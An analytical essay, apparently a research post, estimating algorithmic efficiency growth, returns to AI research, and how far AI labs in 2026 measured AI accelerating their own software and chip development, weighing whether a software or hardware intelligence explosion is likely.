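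The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less computation than any earlier model. By this measure, S grew 16-fold to 60-fold a year. But a model that catches up can learn from the outputs of a stronger existing model, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it helps less in building the most capable model yet, so catch-up estimates probably overstate the gains that drive the feedback loop.

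Some researchers avoid these problems by repeating the same small training run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The chips stay the same, so the gains must come from better software. But METR warns that the contest records only the ideas that worked, and that results from a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may not carry over well to models a thousand times larger.

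Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in S |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
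| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The more recent estimates, at the bottom of the table, also count more kinds of improvement, so they don't show that progress has sped up. Ho thinks much of the recent gain came from better data, including text generated by other models, rather than better algorithms. Both count towards S here.

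### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency seems doubtful. Ho points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tested individual innovations by removing one component at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the computation. All the tested innovations together made the small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped, much as Moravec warned. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total gain was about 76-fold,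 far below 22,000-fold.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, the experiments show a saving of 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 30 times that much computation.

This happens because extra computation reduces a transformer's loss faster. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−u for a transformer and C^−v for an LSTM, where C is the computation used in training. The transformer's saving over an LSTM trained with computation C is then

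$$\text{saving} \propto C^{\,1-v/u}$$

If u and v are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If u is larger, the saving grows as training runs get bigger, even if nobody improves the software.

Extrapolating to the computation used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they could account for improved algorithmic efficiency 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more data, which also helps more at large scales. Together these two innovations account for 88% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale.

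The measured growth of S therefore depends heavily on what researchers compare new models with. If a developer trained the same kind of modern transformer every year with 4.1 times as much computation, roughly the historical rate, its software would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same software would show no improvement when compared with a simpler transformer, because it would be twice as efficient as that transformer every year.

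### Software gains that come from hardware

If this is right, hardware and software are not two separate trends. To see how they overlap, suppose that

$$S = B \times C^{\theta}$$

B changes only when researchers have new ideas, and θ measures how much the value of existing ideas rises as training runs get bigger. A 63% yearly gain in S from a 4.1-fold yearly increase in computation implies a θ of about 0.35.

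With constant spending, C is proportional to H, so effective compute becomes

$$H \times S \propto B \times H^{1.35}$$

At the current 49% yearly growth in H, measured S would rise by about 15% a year even with no new software ideas. When spending was also rising, the same effect added 63% a year. A developer that stopped increasing its budget would therefore lose much of its apparent software progress, even if its researchers remained just as productive.

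Hardware does help software in this way, but this doesn't make growth super-exponential. If H grows at a constant rate, H^1.35 also grows at a constant, somewhat higher rate. In the mutual-help model, by contrast, a higher level of H permanently raises the growth rate of S.

Scale-dependence does affect the condition for acceleration, however. If AI labour benefits from scale in the same way as training, each gain in chips counts 1.35 times:

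$$1.35\,r_H + r_B > 1$$

Here r_B counts only the returns to new software ideas. Suppose software seems to have an r of 1.2, but half of its past growth came from larger training runs. Then r_B is 0.6, too low for software to accelerate alone. Software and hardware could still accelerate together if r for chips were above 0.3, well below the lowest estimate in the previous section. Gundlach's finding therefore weakens the case for a software-only explosion much more than the case for an explosion in both software and hardware.

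Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training computation limits how much algorithms can improve AI, so that if computation stayed constant, AI would stop improving no matter how good its algorithms became. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because developers kept building bigger computers. If computation stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

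There are several reasons to be cautious about the 88% figure. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the study extrapolates its curves over about five orders of magnitude. Its estimates are also sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many recent innovations that the experiments left out, including new ways to divide a model into specialised parts and to reduce the memory it needs. Ho adds that AI improved a great deal in 2025 without much growth in training computation, and that better data can explain this more easily than scale can.

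The 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 is also hard to attribute to scale, because those training runs became smaller over time. S can evidently grow quickly without bigger computers. It is much less certain how quickly S would grow in the most advanced models if their computing power stayed constant.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives unusually direct evidence about the company's most advanced models. It reports the models' loss after pretraining, the main stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

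GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A loss of 0.91 means the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.5 equally likely options. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the other values off OpenAI's graph and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The loss then fell rapidly in 2026. An OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems that had long interested the company's researchers.

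During much of the long plateau before 2026, OpenAI was improving its models in ways other than lowering pretraining loss. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2025, listed in *AI software progress*, found that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also made AI much more capable without reducing its pretraining loss. The sudden fall in loss therefore exaggerates how much AI progress as a whole sped up.

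OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Since more computing power reduces loss even with the same software, the data don't show how much of the improvement came from software (S).

The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the test set is small. Microsoft provides some outside support for the newest results. It tested its MAI-2 model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

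### What a fall in loss is worth

The growth in effective compute would be uncertain even if loss were measured perfectly. No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make some choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. Loss therefore has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. As models approach the floor, each further reduction becomes harder.

Gundlach and colleagues found that in their small transformers, the part of the loss above the floor was proportional to C^−0.093. If OpenAI's models follow the same rule, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies effective compute by

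$$\left(\frac{0.91-\text{floor}}{0.76-\text{floor}}\right)^{1/0.093}$$

The result is about sevenfold with a floor of zero, about 130-fold with a floor of 0.5, and about 1,200-fold with a floor of 0.6, so it depends heavily on the floor, which is unknown. These numbers are only illustrative, because the rule comes from much smaller models trained on different text.

Under this rule, a steady fall in loss would require super-exponential growth in effective compute. With a floor of 0.6, compute's growth rate would need to be nearly twice as high at a loss of 0.76 as at 0.91. Effective compute would have to become infinite when loss reached the floor, so the fall has to slow before then.

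### A step up or a rising rate

The record includes less than a year of fast progress, and it fits both a single increase to a faster steady rate and a rate that is still rising. OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs and the results of several years of research could each produce a one-off burst. If AI's contributions to the research are the main cause, each better model should help produce the next one sooner, and the rate could keep rising.

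Capability tests leave the same question open. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Two straight trends with a break between them fit best, but curves that keep accelerating also fit well. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

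That speed-up preceded the fall in pretraining loss and came largely from post-training. The two events therefore look more like separate steps in different parts of software research than a single accelerating curve. Growth can continue in steps for a long time if researchers keep finding new methods, but super-exponential growth would require the steps to become larger or more frequent.

Pachocki expects a larger step. AI began producing major mathematical results suddenly and with little warning, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. He acknowledges that this research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. But simple insights have gone unnoticed for years, so an AI that reasons well might find many improvements without proportionally more experiments.

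In its study of Anthropic, METR gives automation a larger role than OpenAI does. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

### Estimates of r for software

Software progress can accelerate by itself only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1, however fast progress already is. When research and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency, S, divided by the growth rate of research.

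Cunningham and colleagues assume that S triples every year. They estimate that research inputs have also roughly tripled annually, since each year AI companies doubled or tripled their staff and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives an r of 1. But other estimates of S give very different values of r, as the table shows. The last column shows how much a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate.

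| Yearly gain in S | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.4 | 36% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

If Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain is right, the threshold is only 7%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9%, so the software loop may already be strong enough to accelerate. The loop is far too weak to accelerate if Gundlach's estimate of a 1.6-fold yearly gain is right.

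There are two reasons to be cautious about the more dramatic conclusion. The 9% comes from Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Research inputs are also growing faster than before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs more than triple each year, a given gain in S implies a lower r.

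Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates a slightly different r. This r measures how much more AI labour the software provides each time the total thinking devoted to research doubles, while the supply of chips stays constant. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate based on Epoch AI's data on image recognition and adjust it five times.

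| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the extra ability that more efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Add improvements from post-training | 4 |
| Assume no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Assume no growth in the size of training runs | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

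Only the first number comes directly from data on research and its results, and the others involve a lot of judgment. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final value and put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60%.

The second step, which matters most, is Davidson and Houlden's assumption that a model trained with twice the effective compute is as useful for research as four times as many copies of the old one. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a slightly smaller multiple, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested a larger one. Without this assumption, the final r would be about 0.6, and software progress would slow down.

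The fifth step corrects for scale-dependence. OpenAI's estimate for image classifiers, in which S doubles every 16 months, tracks a fixed level of performance, so it excludes gains that appear only in larger training runs. Epoch AI's estimate includes such gains and gives a doubling time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. If scale matters even more for language models, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, the correction should be larger.

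Even an r above 1 may produce little acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the previous one, where p measures how much extra thinking speeds up research when the supply of chips is constant. With their central values of 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last. If r never fell, the doubling time would halve after 20 doublings, when software had already become a million times as efficient.

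They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, after which progress slows. In this central case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they expect to make software progress about eight times as fast. The feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing again too soon. They estimate a 60% chance that software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

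These forecasts assume that AI researchers can divide the work about as well as people do. Phil Trammell questions this assumption in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, arguing that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold back millions of automated researchers. Data from human teams can't show whether this would happen, because no research field has ever grown so large so quickly.

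### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can do all AI research, its software could still improve by six to 16 orders of magnitude. That much improvement would take 13 to 34 years if software improved threefold each year, or six to 16 years if it improved tenfold each year.

They begin by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to match an expert researcher needs 10²⁸ FLOP of training, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

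One estimate is that after AI matches the efficiency of human learning, it could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude. The largest potential gain comes from training on more data relative to the model's size. The Chinchilla rule suggests that a model should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each of its parameters. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in roughly 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller one that learned for longer could match human performance with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. An AI could also study only relevant material, learn from better explanations, use methods that biology can't, and directly share what it learns with other copies.

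Multiplying the estimates for all these improvements gives a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Gundlach's experiments support a reduction of about that size. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain from several innovations was only two-thirds of what multiplication predicted, and the same ratio would reduce 14 orders of magnitude to about 9.

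The estimate is mostly guesswork, and Davidson and Houlden call it the most uncertain part of their model. The Chinchilla rule describes transformers, and nobody knows whether a similar rule applies to brains. They note that Epoch AI had found no training-efficiency gain much larger than a hundredfold in three years.

Individual parts of the software can reach their limits much sooner than the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If these already use half of the chip's capacity, they can at most become twice as fast. AI might improve such programs quickly because it can easily check whether a new version is faster. Further gains might then have to wait for progress on harder problems, such as finding a better design for the whole model. The result would be a temporary spurt of growth, even if software as a whole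 were still many orders of magnitude from its limits.

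## How far AI already speeds up its own development

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published measurements of how much of their own research is done by AI. These measurements mostly cover software. The best-documented evidence on chips comes from individual projects, in which AI improved part of a design or sped up one step of production.

### What the AI companies measured

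Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to fully autonomous work (AL5). AI "leads" a task (AL4) if it can complete most of it from a brief description while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, but none reached AL5.

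According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index could also make the change look more sudden than it was, because a task counts toward the 26% only once it reaches AL4. If Claude improved gradually at many tasks, a lot of them could reach AL4 within a few months.

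OpenAI tracks how often its AI agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported a 46% success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. For results up to July, another AI agent judged the outcome of each task and OpenAI left out the unclear cases, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). A person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

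Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. A shift toward easier tasks could raise the average success rate considerably without the agents improving at any of them. For example, if half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run models, the average would be 52%. If monitoring made up 70% of the tasks, the average would be 63%.

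In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details. Google DeepMind consulted 12 senior managers and specialists and examined its own records. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but staff fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. An index of 92 tests rose 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one.

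In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, had sped up the company's work, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google had released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, since the October report, so Kavukcuoglu may have seen gains that the report does not cover. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the effect. A general remark from someone with a product to promote is weaker evidence than the October measurements.

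### Who has the ideas

Most of the important ideas at OpenAI still come from people. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. By GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some were developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

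OpenAI classified the text its agents produced by type of research activity and found that very little of it was high-level planning in August. The agents wrote far more code, and they increasingly monitored experiments and helped researchers with technical problems. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

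People may not stay better than AI at choosing research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI is sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. In comments to the company, one OpenAI researcher expressed no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

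### Why activity grows faster than progress

The amount of work AI does has risen much faster than the pace at which AI improves. Infobae reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, 11 times as much as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report, compares this with progress on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. But the two figures cover different periods, and agents that began doing most of their work in the summer may have had little effect on models released by November.

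The amount of code written is a particularly poor measure of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

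A Cobb–Douglas model shows how an eightfold increase can shrink to a much smaller one. If coding has a weight of one-third in research and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by

$$8^{1/3} = 2$$

With a weight of one-half, output rises about 2.8-fold. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of one-third and computing power two-thirds. With those weights and no extra computing power, doubling every researcher's output makes software progress only 26% faster, and a 2.8-fold increase makes it 41% faster.

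A survey at OpenAI allows another rough estimate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Suppose that research goes A times as fast with agents as without them, and that labour has a weight of w and computing power a weight of 1 − w. If the researchers judged these trades correctly, then

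$$A \times 0.6^{\,w} = 1 \qquad\qquad A \times 0.7^{\,1-w} = 1$$

The solution is a w of about 0.41 and an A of about 1.23, which would mean that agents make research about 23% faster and that computing power matters somewhat more than labour. The questions were hypothetical, and people may not be good at answering them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) considered a similar staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but the experiment showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

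These estimates are much lower than METR's finding that Anthropic's AI has been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Anthropic may benefit more from its agents than other companies do, or the agents may help with much more than coding. Growth in computing power could also explain part of the difference.

Some of the additional work has little effect on progress because it wasn't worth doing when it took more effort. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that employees would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as making interactive dashboards. Some of this was exploratory work, which might occasionally lead to an important discovery. Employees reported a 50% gain in productivity, although most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

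Faster coding also causes delays in other work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

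### AI in chip design

Google began using AI to lay out chips well before coding agents became common. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, most of which are memory. It places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score that rewards short wires and penalises crowding. It finished a layout in under six hours. They reported that its layouts were at least as good as those of human engineers, who could need months. Google has since used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU chips. In 2024 the company said that AlphaChip's layouts for the Trillium generation had wires 6.2% shorter on average than human layouts.

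Other chip-design researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the method in 2023 and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software usually did better. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, argued that the original comparisons were unfair and that Google had not released enough data to check them. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as the paper's method required, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it.

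Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works for Google, but not that it beats the best alternatives. Even if all of Google's claims are correct, 6% shorter wires contribute only modestly to hardware efficiency (H), which grows by about 49% a year.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, Google has used it for data-centre scheduling, hardware design and AI training. AlphaEvolve made one of the low-level programs that multiply matrices during Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%. Judging by these figures, that program took up only about 5% of the training time, so the overall gain was small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

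Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had also found unnecessary bits in a chip circuit that multiplies matrices, and that an upcoming TPU would include the simplified version. Engineers had checked that the circuit still gave correct results. AI therefore improved hardware that will run later AI, but the change affected one circuit in a design that people had already optimised.

OpenAI's models have also helped design a chip. In October 2025, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the models had greatly reduced the area of some components and helped bring the schedule forward. He added that human designers could have found all the improvements, but might have needed another month. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* reports that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt as the commercial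 systems it was tested against. Most of that advantage could come from specialisation, because Jalapeño only runs models and doesn't train them. The result doesn't show how much AI contributed.

Chip manufacturers use computers to calculate the patterns for masks, the stencils through which a chip-printing machine shines light. These calculations are slow because light bends around such small features, and the mask has to correct for it. In 2024, TSMC adopted NVIDIA's cuLitho software to do them on GPUs. NVIDIA said that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems, and that an AI method doubled the speed again. This is one of the clearest cases of better chips and better software together speeding up hardware development.

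### What still waits for physical work

The table compares how far AI has come at each stage of the two kinds of research.

| Stage | What AI does | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | |
| Choosing ideas | Suggests and refines some | Human judgement |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Human review |
| Testing ideas | Launches and monitors many experiments | Computing power |
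| Training a new model | Monitors the run and fixes problems | Months of computation |
| **Chips** | | |
| Design | Improves circuits and places blocks | Human decisions and checks that the design works |
| Masks | Speeds up the calculations | Making the masks |
| Manufacturing | Helps inspect wafers and adjust machines | Months of processing in the factory |
| Supply | Helps plan production | Factories, memory and electricity |

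The Semiconductor Industry Association has estimated that wafers for advanced chips spend 14 to 20 weeks in the factory. If the first version has a serious fault, engineers must correct the design and wait again. Suppose that a new chip takes 30 months to develop, including six months of waiting for test chips, and another nine months to produce in quantity. If AI made the other 24 months of development work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 39 months to 17.4. Chip companies can release chips more often by working on several generations at once, but they still can't learn from a chip until it has been made.

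Software gains reach users much sooner. The Tribune reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut the cost of running its models by 20%. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Argon agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. Both companies got more out of chips they already owned. At the same threefold yearly rate, a 20% cost reduction equals about two and a half months of progress in algorithmic efficiency.

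AI can do even less about shortages. A better chip design doesn't help much if buyers can't get the memory to go with it. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said in a January interview that a lack of memory chips was limiting how fast AI could grow. He expected another shortage to follow once that one ended (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

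### Whether the two fields are accelerating each other

Hardware clearly speeds up software research, since the same chips run both the experiments and the agents that help design them. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, has described a post-training team asking for more use of Argon instead of more chips. Software seems to speed up hardware development much less. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve improved particular parts of chips, but the improvements had no effect until the next generation of chips was made. The evidence is therefore closer to the earlier model, in which only one field helps the other, than to the model in which each field raises the other's growth rate.

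It is harder to judge whether software has a self-sustaining loop of its own. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Those inputs have been growing fast. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Google attributed Argon's above-trend results to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. To test for such a loop, a company would have to hold its staff and computing power constant and see whether each new model still shortened the time to the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a rough calibration that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree, but think newer systems are probably close to the threshold.

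A one-off gain in productivity would also explain much of the evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports that some observers see AI's role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, progress should speed up while researchers adopt the tools, then settle at a steady rate that is faster than before. This levelling-off had not begun by October, when agents' success rates and workloads were still rising quickly. But the rising share of automated work could explain this by itself, so the trend doesn't rule out a one-off gain.

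The most important missing number is the share of chip research that AI performs. Suppose AI performs 26% of software research, and the returns to research (r) in software are 1.2. Software then contributes about 0.31 (0.26 × 1.2) towards the total of 1 that the two fields need for acceleration, and chips would have to contribute the other 0.69. If r for chip research is 3, AI would need to perform 23% of it, but if r is 0.9, as NVIDIA's recent spending suggests, AI would need to perform 76%. Improving a few circuits and layouts probably amounts to far less than either share. A survey of tasks at NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, like Anthropic's survey of its own staff's work, could show how large the gap is.
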